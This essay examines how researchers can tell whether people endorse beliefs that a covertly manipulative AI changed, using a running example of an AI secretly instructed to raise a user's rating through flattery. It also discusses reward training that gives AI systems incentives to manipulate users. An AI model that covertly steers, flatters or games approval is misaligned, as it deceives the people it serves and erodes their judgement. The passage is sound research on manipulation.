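# Separating endorsement of a new belief from endorsement of how an AI produced it

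## What people can be asked after an AI has changed their mind

Conversational AI systems can change what people believe, sometimes while pursuing a goal the person does not know about. Researchers who study this influence usually ask people to rate a claim before and after a conversation, and then tell them what the system was doing. They can then ask whether the person stands by the new belief and whether she accepts how the AI produced it. A person may say yes to one question and no to the other, and researchers do not agree on which combination of answers counts as endorsing the change.

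Suppose a woman called Ruth takes part in such a study. She reads the claim that a financial adviser is worth the money for someone on an average income, and rates it 40 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 100 (complete agreement). She then discusses it with an AI for 15 minutes. The AI gives her some arguments, for instance that an adviser can stop a client from selling everything in a bad month. It also tells her, more than once, that she reasons about money better than most people. Afterwards she rates the claim 70. The researchers then tell her that the AI had instructions to raise her rating and not to reveal this, and that it flattered her on purpose.

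### The debrief and what can follow it

That last step is the debrief, which discloses after a conversation what the AI was trying to do and how it did it. Research ethics standards already require something similar. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* reproduces the American Psychological Association's standard, under which psychologists must explain any deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data. Northern Illinois University asks researchers to disclose the real nature of the study, their reasons for the deception and its extent.

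A debrief could arguably meet these requirements and still tell people too little. If the researchers told Ruth only that the AI had a hidden goal, she could judge the secrecy but not the flattery, because she would not know that the flattery was a tactic. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller model, a chat interface that exposes manipulation during the conversation. The prototype highlights the manipulative wording in a reply, names the tactic, explains how it may influence the user and identifies the hidden incentive it could serve. If Ruth received the same information afterwards, she would have specific tactics to judge. She would learn how she came to her 70, but not whether the claim is true, because the information does not change the strength of the argument about selling in a bad month.

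The simplest thing to measure next is retention, which means still holding the new belief after the debrief. The researchers show Ruth the same scale again. If she now answers 67, she has kept 27 of the 30 points she moved:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{67-40}{70-40} = 0.9$$

Many studies don't ask participants about their belief again after the debrief. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) both took 0–100 ratings before and after the conversation, and debriefed participants only after the second rating. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did repeat its measure after the debrief, but it measured a choice rather than a belief. Participants picked a book using a search engine or a chatbot, then decided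 whether to keep it or take a dollar instead. After the debrief, they chose between the book and the dollar again.

Belief endorsement is a person's judgement, after the debrief, that she stands by the new belief. This requires more than retention. Ruth may answer 67 because she has not gone back over the arguments, or because she remembers her last answer and wants to look consistent. She may even have tried to return to 40 but still found the claim plausible, since people cannot drop a belief simply by deciding to. In that case she holds the belief but disowns it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes the same split in matters of taste. Someone can enjoy a film and wish that she didn't, which the paper calls a guilty pleasure.

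A person can also keep less of the shift but endorse where they end up. Ruth might discount some of what the AI told her, fall back to 58, and stand firmly by 58 as her considered view. She has retained only 60% of the shift, though she is still well above where she began. A researcher who recorded only the ratings would conclude that the Ruth at 67 was more committed than the Ruth at 58.

Method approval is a person's judgement, after the debrief, that the way the AI changed their mind was acceptable. Ruth would be judging the AI's secrecy and flattery, not her view of financial advisers. She can approve of the method without denying that it was manipulation. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user, and by that definition the AI manipulated Ruth whatever she thinks about it. Shen and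 colleagues likewise treat whether something is manipulation as a separate question from whether it is wrong. Ruth could agree that the AI manipulated her but not mind because so little was at stake.

There is a close precedent for asking people both whether they endorse a belief and whether they approve of how it was produced. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's preferences should be, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one comes to have them. They argue that a preference can satisfy someone's meta-preferences and still have an objectionable history. Ruth's case concerns a belief rather than a preference, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Ashton and Franklin concede that the literature uses "preference" loosely enough to include beliefs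 about the world, and that much of the discussion of preference manipulation is also about beliefs.

### Four combinations of answers

Ruth can endorse the new belief or not, and she can endorse the method or not, which gives four possibilities. In the table, "keeps" means that she still holds the new belief and stands by it, and "drops" means that she gives it up.

| | Approves of the method | Condemns the method |
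|---|---|---|
| Keeps the belief | Ruth still thinks an adviser is worth paying for, and regards the flattery as ordinary sales talk. | *Kept but condemned:* Ruth still thinks an adviser is worth paying for, and says the AI had no business flattering her for a purpose it hid. |
| Drops the belief | *Approved but dropped:* Ruth has no complaint about how the AI went about it, but on reflection she no longer thinks an adviser is worth paying for. | Ruth goes back to her old view of advisers and says the AI should not have treated her that way. |

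The two named cells are the dissociations, where a person's answers about the belief and the method differ, one favourable and the other unfavourable. Most of the disagreement that follows concerns these cells, because in the other two it makes little practical difference which answer one consults. It is also easiest to tell in these cells that a person has judged two things. When Ruth gives two favourable answers, she may have considered the belief and the method separately, or she may have formed one good impression and reported it twice.

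A person who still rates the claim near 70 but will not stand by it fits neither row. Researchers who measure only retention will count that person as having kept the belief, so a table based on ratings alone probably overstates the number of people in the top row. Data withdrawal could also distort the columns. Participants have a right to withdraw their data once they learn of the deception, and those who most object to the method seem most likely to do so, which would remove some of the answers that condemn it.

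### Why researchers want the person's own verdict

A measure of belief change cannot by itself separate welcome influence from unwelcome influence. If Ruth moves from 40 to 70 on a scale, the score is the same whether she responded to a sound argument or to a compliment. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of belief and behaviour change "persuasive efficacy" where they define it, but acknowledge in a footnote that the interactions behind the change may include both persuasive and manipulative cues. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reject treating any large departure from a person's starting point as harm, because people change without anyone manipulating them and many changes do them good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed.

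A more careful baseline would be what Ruth would believe if she had never met the AI. That comparison isolates the AI's contribution but doesn't show whether she objects to it. Ashton and Franklin raise this problem with technical proposals for recommender systems, the software that selects what users see. Some users like how a system has changed their tastes, and Ashton and Franklin argue that only the user's own higher-order preferences can separate a welcome change from an unwelcome one. Checking the facts would help with some beliefs but less with Ruth's, because what counts as "worth the money" depends partly on what she values.

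So researchers ask the person whose mind was changed. Ideally they would ask her before the influence occurs, and Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender could do this. This is impossible with covert influence because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe, people cannot consent to influence they are unaware of. Ruth can first give an informed opinion at the debrief. Researchers cannot directly observe whether the influence was legitimate, so they use her later judgement as a proxy.

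Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give this idea a formal shape under the name of reflective endorsement. They write $\tau$ for the whole course of an interaction and $\theta_T$ for the person's preferences at the end of it. $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she is with that course when she looks back from that end point, and a system passes if her dissatisfaction stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

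$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

They do not rely on this condition alone. Separate constraints limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, and forbid it to worsen her factual errors. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use retrospective judgement in a negative form. They count expressions of regret in chat transcripts as signs that an AI has led a user to act against her own values. They add that the absence of regret does not show that all is well, because a user may never notice the problem or never return to mention it. That is a reason to ask people directly and not to treat silence as approval.

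People generally refine their views over time and know more at the end than at the start, which is a reason to trust their later judgement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents this rationale and then a problem with it. In the paper's example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep to her plan. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and endorses the result, though it would have horrified her at the time she made the request.

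Developers routinely train AI systems on human approval, so the problem extends beyond Alice's case. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes how rewarding a system for positive feedback gives it an incentive to obtain that feedback by any means that work, including manipulation. Asking people after the debrief does not obviously remove this incentive. If developers rewarded an AI whenever people like Ruth stood by their new beliefs, training would favour conversations that left people ready to defend those beliefs, whether or not they were better informed. Asking whether people approve of the method is not a safe alternative, since a system could in principle also shift their standards for acceptable influence. Ashton and Franklin raise a parallel worry that a recommender built to respect higher-order preferences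 might act to change them.

### One question or two

A researcher might ask Ruth, "Are you glad the AI changed your mind?" The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, advises survey writers to avoid double-barreled questions, which require people to evaluate more than one concept at once. Its example is a question about how much confidence people have in President Obama to handle domestic and foreign policy. The question to Ruth is also double-barreled, even though it has no "and", because it covers both her new belief and how the AI produced it.

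Ruth may well answer no if she keeps the belief but condemns the method, because she is thinking of the flattery. She may also answer no if she approves of the method but drops the belief, because she now thinks the AI moved her in the wrong direction. Two people who disagree about both the belief and the method could therefore give the same answer, and a yes is just as ambiguous. The wording also presupposes that the AI changed her mind, so someone who believes she worked it out for herself has no good answer.

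The formal version has the same problem, because Kanwal and Tran's $\tau$ includes the AI's actions as well as the person's beliefs. A high dissatisfaction score could reflect a complaint about either, and they don't settle which parts of the interaction a person should be able to wish had been different. Separate scales avoid the problem, at least in principle, though their items need careful wording. The questionnaire in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) has one scale for people's attitude to a policy, another for the acceptability of the campaign that promoted it, and a third for the organisation behind the campaign. Ruth, too, might accept the belief, excuse the AI and blame the firm that wrote its instructions.

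Ruth's answers about the belief and the method still have to be interpreted. On one view, she endorses the change if she stands by the belief after the debrief, whatever she thinks of the method. On a stricter view, she must also accept the method, because the way a person is influenced can wrong her even when the outcome does her no harm. On a sceptical view, neither answer proves endorsement, because the influence she is judging may have produced both.

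## The view that standing by the belief is enough

Suppose Ruth goes back over the case for financial advisers after the debrief. She stands by her new belief but is angry about the flattery. On the most lenient of the three views, she has endorsed the change, and her anger is a separate complaint about how the AI behaved. People who hold this view can still think the flattery was wrong. They claim only that whether Ruth accepts her new belief depends on what she thinks of the belief. They therefore count *kept but condemned* as endorsement and *approved but dropped* as refusal to endorse.

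### Where a belief came from and what supports it now

The main argument for the view is that a belief should depend on the evidence for it. Whether an adviser is worth the money depends on what advisers charge, what they do for their clients and what a client wants from her savings. Nothing the AI did to Ruth in 15 minutes changes any of that. If she gave up the belief only because she disliked how she got it, she would be treating a fact about the conversation as evidence about advisers.

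The word "because" can introduce either a cause of a belief or grounds for it, so the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory helps cause his belief and is also his grounds for it, a reason that might justify it. But many causes are not grounds. Ruth believes what she does partly because an AI told her that she reasons well about money. The compliment helps explain her belief without supporting it, and she would never offer it as a reason if a friend asked why she was paying for an adviser.

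Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls something an irrelevant influence if it affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Upbringing similarly shapes people's views on religion and politics. Vavova points out that if every such influence made a belief irrational, the result would be mass scepticism. A defender of the lenient view can add that people often stand by beliefs with accidental histories, and nobody concludes that they don't really accept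 them.

A person can also find new reasons for a belief without changing it. Suppose Ruth moved to 70 mostly because she enjoyed the compliments, and barely examined the argument about selling in a bad month. The debrief annoys her, so she checks the argument. She remembers that years ago she sold a fund in a bad month and bought it back at a higher price. She looks up what an adviser charges and works out that avoiding one such mistake would pay for several years of fees. She answers 70 again, but her reasons are now her own history and a calculation she can repeat. The flattery explains how she came to think about the question, but it is not one of her reasons for the answer.

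In this version, *kept but condemned* is not puzzling. Ruth can say both that the AI should not have flattered her and that she is right about advisers, because one statement is about the AI and the other is about advisers. A researcher who refused to say that she endorses the belief would be denying that she accepts something she has just checked and defended.

### Better off by her own judgement

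Another argument for the view comes from the debate about nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without removing any options. Enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out is a common example. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in their 2008 book *Nudge* that they wanted to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden explains in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) that they were contrasting the chooser's judgement with that of the official who designs the nudge. Sunstein defends the standard in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) by arguing that welfare is what matters and that people's own judgements are a good, if imperfect, test of it. By the same reasoning, if Ruth says she is better off with her new view of advisers, a researcher should hesitate to overrule her on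 the ground that the method was bad.

Sunstein's easiest cases are nudges that help someone do what he already wanted to do. Luke, for example, wants to take his heart medication but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. In a harder case, Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off. Afterwards he is glad, and cannot imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings went against his earlier wishes but satisfy his later ones, and Sunstein suggests that direct inquiries into people's welfare might settle which should count. Ruth is more like Jonathan than Luke, because she did not start out wanting to think better of advisers. The lenient view depends on the later judgement counting, and after a debrief that judgement is usually better informed than the earlier one.

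Sunstein also describes cases in which the person would have been content either way. When Mary's insurer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, she prefers that plan. Had it enrolled her in an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have preferred that one. Thomas, who is seriously ill, will have an operation or refuse it depending on which losses his doctor emphasises. Sunstein admits that the standard gives no way to choose between the two nudges in such cases, and he recalls the last lines of Orwell's *1984*, in which the hero has learned to love Big Brother. Ruth may be in the same position, since a second AI might have flattered her in the other direction, and she might have ended at 20 and stood by that.

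He answers that people's own verdicts still rule out some outcomes. If Gretchen's employer rearranges the cafeteria so that she notices the salads first, and she turns out not to like salad, the nudge fails the standard. By the same reasoning, the influence on Ruth fails if she disowns the new belief, so if she stands by it, the influence has passed a test that it could have failed.

In a 2018 reply to Sunstein, Sugden argues that even the verdict afterwards is less stable than this suggests. Thomas may be happy to have the operation while he is thinking in his doctor's terms, but shortly before it he reads a medical website that presents the same facts the other way round and wishes he had chosen differently. Since his judgement changes with the presentation, we cannot use it to decide which presentation he should have had. A good debrief partly meets this objection, because Ruth gives her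 verdict after someone has shown her how the AI steered her. If the researchers also gave her the best case against advisers and she still stood by her belief, her answer would not depend on having heard only one side. If they only named the tactics, most of Sugden's objection would still stand.

Being better off is also different from being right. Someone could be happier for believing a comforting falsehood about her health, but her happiness wouldn't be evidence that the belief was true. The difference matters less for Ruth because "worth the money" depends partly on what she values, and she is the best authority on that. It would matter a great deal if the claim were about how often advisers' clients sell in a bad month. The appeal to people's own judgement therefore supports the lenient view most when beliefs are partly about values. For plainly factual beliefs, the lenient view depends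 almost entirely on the argument from evidence.

### What later approval can show about an earlier refusal

In *A philosophical examination of coercion for mental health issues* (1993), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer asks what could justify treating psychiatric patients against their will. One answer is that many of them approve later. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), which followed psychiatric patients after discharge, quotes his response to that answer. He argues that later approval may show that the doctors were right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal", but that it does not remove the force of that refusal.

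This claim is more careful than saying that the patient consented after the fact. Eric Chwang, who defends the idea of subsequent consent, reports the common objection that consent concerns the present or the future. Donald VanDeVeer, one of the critics Chwang quotes, finds it "surpassingly mysterious" that later consent could take away a right the person held earlier. Wertheimer treats the later approval as evidence, so his argument doesn't require it to change the patient's earlier rights. Similarly, a pupil's later exam results might show that her teacher was right to discount her protests.

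The researchers didn't ask Ruth beforehand whether the AI could flatter her into a higher rating. If they had, she would probably have refused. Someone applying Wertheimer's argument would say that her considered support for the belief shows that this refusal would have deserved less weight than it would have seemed to deserve.

I don't think the argument carries over whole, and the misfit is worth spelling out.

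A doctor can argue that illness distorted a patient's refusal, but nothing comparable distorted Ruth's. Wertheimer also relies on a "reasonable number" of patients coming to approve, so his argument suits policies better than individual cases. If 80 of 100 participants stood by their new beliefs, researchers would learn something about running such conversations but very little about whether Ruth accepts her own belief. Most importantly, if Ruth keeps the belief but condemns the method, she has given up her doubts about advisers but not her objection to the flattery. Her later verdict is a reason to give less weight to the 40 she started with, but not to discount an objection she still holds.

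### When the method is evidence about the belief

The argument from evidence goes too far if it implies that Ruth can ignore the debrief. Vavova attributes roughly that position to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that people with good reasons for a belief can consider themselves lucky that their upbringing inclined them towards it. She finds the consequences absurd. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine, because she has learned that she was badly placed to judge.

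In Vavova's central example, a woman in an experiment watches a short video and then reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince her, and she buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then send her a kind of debrief by email, saying that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data. They cannot tell her which half she was in. She would be reasoning badly if she concluded that, since pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must have been lucky enough to see the video without the cues. She would be using the belief in question as evidence that the thinking behind it was sound.

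The principle Vavova draws from this is that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. The reason is independent if it does not rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. She deliberately gives no formula for the size of the revision, but a simple one suits a case like this if Ruth's rating stands for her confidence in the claim. Suppose the debrief tells Ruth that the AI gave real figures to half the participants and invented ones to the other half, without telling her which she heard. She thinks the real figures would justify a 70, and that without them she would still be at 40. She should then settle halfway:

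$$0.5 \times 70 + 0.5 \times 40 = 55$$

The answer would be 61 if the chance of invented figures were 30%, and 49 if it were 70%. If she stayed at 70, she would be assuming that her figures were real.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, proposes a narrower test. Learning about an irrelevant influence should lower someone's confidence only if the influence put her at risk of breaking her own standards of reasoning. Elga compares this to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair judgement without warning. She should become much less confident in the calculation, even if it is flawless. Flattery may have affected Ruth in a similar but milder way. She does not regard compliments as evidence about advisers, so if the compliments made the AI's arguments seem better than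 they were, she was reasoning in a way she rejects.

Elga and Vavova disagree about influences that change the standards themselves. Elga imagines two universities that teach different standards of reasoning, which their students then apply perfectly. He argues that such a student has no special reason to doubt his conclusions, only the general sceptical worry that anyone might be coherent and wrong. Vavova thinks Cohen should lose confidence, because he has no independent reason to think Oxford was better placed than Harvard and someone must be wrong. An AI could change Ruth's standards by persuading her that people on average incomes should always defer to professionals about money. By Elga's test, she could keep her belief about advisers if it fitted her new standard. Vavova's test seems better suited to a debrief, because the AI had instructions to raise a rating whether or not the claim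 was true, and that is an independent reason to suspect error.

Even so, Vavova does not require people to prove that they are reliable before they keep a belief. She agrees with White that this demand leads to general scepticism. Ruth has to respond to what she learns in the debrief, but she doesn't have to show that nothing else has ever misled her.

How much the debrief should move her depends on what the AI did. Suppose it cited a nonexistent national survey as showing that people on average incomes who pay an adviser retire with twice the savings of those who do not. Learning that the survey does not exist gives her both a complaint about the method and a reason to doubt the belief. If the survey was most of her reason for moving to 70, her rating should fall to wherever her other reasons leave it. It might even fall slightly below 40, since an AI that had a good true figure would presumably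 have used it. If she still answers 67, either she has found other grounds or she still holds the belief without enough support, perhaps through inertia.

In the original case, the AI flattered Ruth, but its argument about selling in a bad month was sound. The debrief leaves her wondering only whether she weighed that argument properly. Joshua Schechter, in a reply to Elga, describes the natural thought that a belief based partly on an irrelevant factor does not solely reflect the evidence, and so deserves less confidence. Ruth can address this by weighing the argument again on another day, or by trying it on a friend who hasn't been flattered. In *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors*, Yarandi uses the term "gray cases" for those in which learning about an influence causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the person then has a reason that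 recommends, but does not require, doing something to settle the worry. If Ruth checks and falls back to 58, she has allowed for the flattery without giving up the belief.

The compliment, if true, counts slightly against the claim, because someone who reasons about money better than most people has less need of an adviser. When Ruth learns that the AI said this only to please her, she loses a small reason to manage without one, and her rating could reasonably go up. Vavova's principle allows this, since the right revision may be upwards, downwards or none at all.

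True statements can mislead too if the AI chose them to favour one side. An AI instructed to raise Ruth's rating had no reason to dwell on fees, or on how little attention a simple savings plan may need. Once she knows its goal, she has reason to look for what it left out, even if everything it said was accurate. A defender of the lenient view should therefore say that standing by the belief is enough if the person has treated the debrief as possible evidence about the belief, and not only as information about the AI.

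### A true belief planted by a lie

Suppose the AI invented the survey, but an adviser really would be worth the money for Ruth. If she drops the belief after the debrief, she has not endorsed it, even though it is true. Dropping it may still be reasonable. In one of Vavova's examples, a layperson who disagrees with the world's experts about the size of a dinosaur should defer to them, even if the layperson is right by luck. If Ruth instead keeps the belief because she has since compared the fees with the cost of her own past mistake, she endorses it, and on this view the lie makes no difference.

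The lenient view is awkward when she keeps the belief but has no other grounds for it. Suppose she shrugs off the fact that the survey was invented, says she still thinks so, and happens to be right. Taken literally, the lenient view counts this as endorsement. But being right doesn't make her any more reasonable, just as it didn't for the pilot whose fuel calculation happened to be correct.

A defender could accept this result and say that endorsing a belief is different from being justified in it, since people often sincerely stand by badly supported beliefs. But the defender could then no longer use the argument from evidence, and Ruth's authority over her own mind would be the only support left for the view. It seems better to count standing by a belief as endorsement only when the person can give grounds that do not depend on the lie. Researchers would then have to ask people why they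 stand by a belief as well as whether they do, and some who firmly stand by their beliefs would not count as endorsing them.

A critic might still object that Ruth would never have looked into fees if the AI had not lied to her, so even her good grounds are a product of the lie. The defender replies, using White's distinction again, that the lie helps explain why she looked into the question but is not one of her reasons for the answer. The lie wronged her, and she can resent it, complain about it and refuse to use the AI again. Giving up a belief she now has good reason to hold would not undo the wrong and would leave her worse informed.

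This reply is a problem when researchers want to evaluate the AI as well as the belief. If Ruth checks carefully afterwards and finds good grounds, an AI that lied to her gets the same result as one that argued honestly, even though the lying AI got that result because of her checking. The defender can answer that belief endorsement was never meant to grade AI systems, and that method approval exists for that purpose. Anyone who wants "endorsing the change" to also cover what the AI did to Ruth will have to require more than her standing by the belief.

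## The view that the person must also accept the method

On a stricter view, Ruth endorses the change in her belief only if she stands by the new belief and also accepts how the AI produced it. If she keeps the belief but condemns the method (*kept but condemned*), that counts as refusing to endorse the change, even when the belief is well supported.

The case for this view starts from the difference between Ruth's belief about advisers and the change that produced it. She can assess the belief by thinking about advisers, but the change happened to her over 15 minutes, and the flattery was part of it. Similarly, a patient can be delighted with the result of an operation and still object that the surgeon forged her signature on the consent form. It would be odd to say that she endorsed what the surgeon did, or that her good health resolved her complaint.

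The lenient view also relies on people's authority over their own lives, the idea behind "as judged by themselves". A defender of the strict view can appeal to the same authority, because Ruth has given two verdicts and a researcher who reports only the favourable one is choosing between them for her. The unfavourable verdict may also matter more to other people. Her belief about advisers mostly concerns her, but the AI can use the same tactics on the next person, who may not check the arguments afterwards. If researchers record that Ruth endorsed the change, a developer could cite her endorsement as a reason to leave the flattery in.

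### Christman's three conditions

The philosopher John Christman gave this kind of view a precise form in 1991. He argued that whether a person is autonomous, or self-governing, with respect to a desire depends on how the desire arose. Mele quotes his three conditions in full in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993).

The first condition requires that the person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. People seldom watch their desires form, so the second half applies in most cases. It also covers Ruth, who could not attend to the flattery as a tactic because the AI hid its purpose. Her condemnation of the process, once the debrief reveals it, is good but not conclusive evidence that she would have resisted. She might instead have discounted the compliments and kept listening to the argument about selling in a bad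 month.

The second condition excludes cases where the person failed to resist because something inhibited her self-reflection. If Ruth noticed the compliments but was too pleased to wonder about them, her silence at the time would not count in the AI's favour.

The third condition requires the person's self-reflection to be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Ruth would fail even this low standard if she told herself that the AI could not have been flattering her because everything it said about her was true. Mele points out that the third condition refers back to the self-reflection in the first, but the first mentions only attending. A person can attend to a process without asking whether she minds it, so a debrief that merely informs Ruth of the flattery may not make her reflect on it.

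If Ruth would have resisted, she fails the first condition however she feels about her belief now, which is the result the strict view needs. But Mele points out that the rationality requirement applies only to past reflection, whether actual or hypothetical. Someone could acquire a desire sensibly and later cling to it for no good reason. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well, which Mele calls a step in a promising direction. The same problem arises with beliefs. Even if the AI had argued honestly and Ruth had formed her belief properly, she could still refuse to reconsider it after advisers tripled their fees.

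### What changes with beliefs

Christman wrote these conditions for desires, so they need some adjustment to fit Ruth's belief. Someone who resists a desire is deciding not to become a person who wants that thing, but resisting a belief because one would rather not hold it is wishful thinking. Ruth can sensibly resist only the way the AI was leading her to the belief, so the first condition must concern the method alone. The third must be more demanding, because a taste for silk shirts needs no evidence and a view about advisers does.

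A belief can also acquire a second history. In one version of Ruth's case, she compares an adviser's fees with the cost of her own past mistake, and her belief then rests on a process that she carried out herself and had no wish to resist. If only the first history counts, a belief that started badly remains compromised whatever she does later. If the latest one counts, *kept but condemned* can satisfy Christman's conditions. The strict view's best reply is to separate the belief as Ruth now holds it, with respect to which she is autonomous, from the change that the AI made, which she rejects. This reply preserves the view but narrows it, because the view no longer gives anyone a reason to question her belief.

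Christman's later revisions to his account give the strict view less support. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out the 2009 version, which concerns a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". That description hardly fits an opinion about advisers. The person must be able to act on the value and reflect on it critically. Christman then imagines her reflecting on it repeatedly, in varied conditions, with an adequate description of how it arose and with nothing distorting her thinking. She would be alienated from the value if she felt and judged that it had no place in an acceptable story of her life. She is autonomous if this reflection would not leave her alienated in that way.

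The "adequate description" is much like a debrief. In Christman's 1991 version, the test is whether the person resists the process, whereas in the 2009 version she considers the process and then accepts or repudiates the *result*. If Ruth knows all about the flattery and feels at home with her belief, she passes the 2009 version but fails the 1991 version, so the 1991 version is the one that supports the strict view.

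### Whether it is enough not to object

The 2009 version also replaced the requirement that a person identify with her desires, found in earlier accounts, notably Harry Frankfurt's, with the requirement that she not feel alienated from them. Christman thought "identify" was ambiguous. If it means only acknowledging that one has the desire, the requirement is too weak, and if it means endorsing the desire wholeheartedly, the requirement is too strong for ordinary, conflicted people. He meant the new requirement to fall between the two.

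Quante replies that "alienated" is ambiguous in the same way. If only deep alienation disqualifies a person, the test is too weak, and if any alienation does, it is as demanding as the one Christman rejected. He distinguishes six verdicts that someone might reach about a trait. They fit a method of influence fairly well:

| Verdict | Ruth's view of how the AI changed her mind |
|---|---|
| Wholehearted endorsement | She would want anyone to discuss money with her in this way. |
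| Mere endorsement | She thinks it was acceptable on the whole. |
| Neutral judgement | She has thought about it and it makes no difference to her. |
| Suspended judgement | She has not made up her mind. |
| Mere rejection | She thinks the AI should not have flattered her. |
| Deep rejection | She is so shaken that she can no longer make decisions about money. |

Frankfurt and Christman agree about the top and bottom rows but disagree about the middle ones. The first four rows pass if the strict view requires only that Ruth not reject the method, but only the first two pass if she must identify with it. In the usual case of *kept but condemned*, the person merely rejects the method, which Christman's test would allow if it is read as ruling out only deep alienation. A defender of the strict view therefore has to treat a much milder objection as decisive than Christman did.

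Quante's own position is an even bigger problem for an argument based on autonomy. He holds that autonomy depends on the capacity to evaluate oneself critically, and that a negative verdict expresses this capacity as well as a positive one. On his account, deep rejection is incompatible with autonomy only because it stops the person functioning. By this standard, Ruth is exercising her autonomy when she condemns the flattery, so her condemnation can't show that she lacks it. Endorsement, however, requires a positive verdict. Someone who votes against a proposal after careful thought has acted autonomously but has not endorsed it. The strict view therefore depends only on Ruth's verdict on the method, though theories of autonomy explain why that verdict deserves respect.

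Quante also suggests that we should presume people autonomous until someone raises a specific ground for doubt. A similar presumption would keep the strict view from demanding too much, since nobody can approve the origins of all her beliefs and most of those origins are not in question. Once a debrief has put the origin of a belief in question, Ruth has to say whether she objects to it. This is a reason to require only that she not object, rather than that she approve, though the choice also affects how researchers should word their items.

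### How manipulation can wrong someone who likes the result

Few philosophers would agree that Ruth's complaint is empty if she is better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) finds few if any defences of the claim that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. In one of its examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may have done the right thing on balance, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. This suggests that the manipulation was *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counted against what he did even if other reasons outweighed it.

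Robert Noggle's 1996 account explains how this is possible. He defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on what is less relevant, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The AI tried to make Ruth's pleasure in a compliment affect her view of advisers, so by this definition it manipulated her even if her new belief is true. An attempt need not succeed, so this would hold even if she had stayed at 40. Noggle's 2025 account supports the strict view less well, because it says that manipulation works by inducing a mistake and is bad because mistakes are bad. If Ruth later corrects her mistake, it is less clear what complaint she still has, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the account adequately explains people's sense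 that manipulation violates them.

Massimo Renzo comes closer to that sense. He argues that a manipulator uses another person's reasoning for an end the manipulator has chosen, even when that end is the person's own good. The AI was aiming to move Ruth's rating in a particular direction before she said anything.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk goes further and argues that manipulation doesn't require bad reasons at all. He thinks manipulators are negligent, in that they don't choose their means of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. One of his examples is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because the arguments will win her votes. By this account, even the sound argument about selling in a bad month was part of the manipulation if the AI chose it only for its effect on Ruth's rating.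 Ruth could then have excellent grounds for her belief, all supplied by the AI, and still object to how it selected them. The account also classes much ordinary advocacy as manipulation, so some people who learn at a debrief that they were manipulated in this sense will reasonably not mind.

Sarah Buss raises a serious objection to basing the wrong on autonomy. She argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not always reject it, since courtship often involves a fair amount of it. She may well be right that no one can presume Ruth would object, but after the debrief no one needs to, because Ruth has said that she does.

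### Gibert's counterexamples

*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) defends the claim that manipulation is *wrong by default*, meaning that an act can be wrong simply because it is manipulation, so every instance needs a justification. The justification may outweigh the wrong or remove it.

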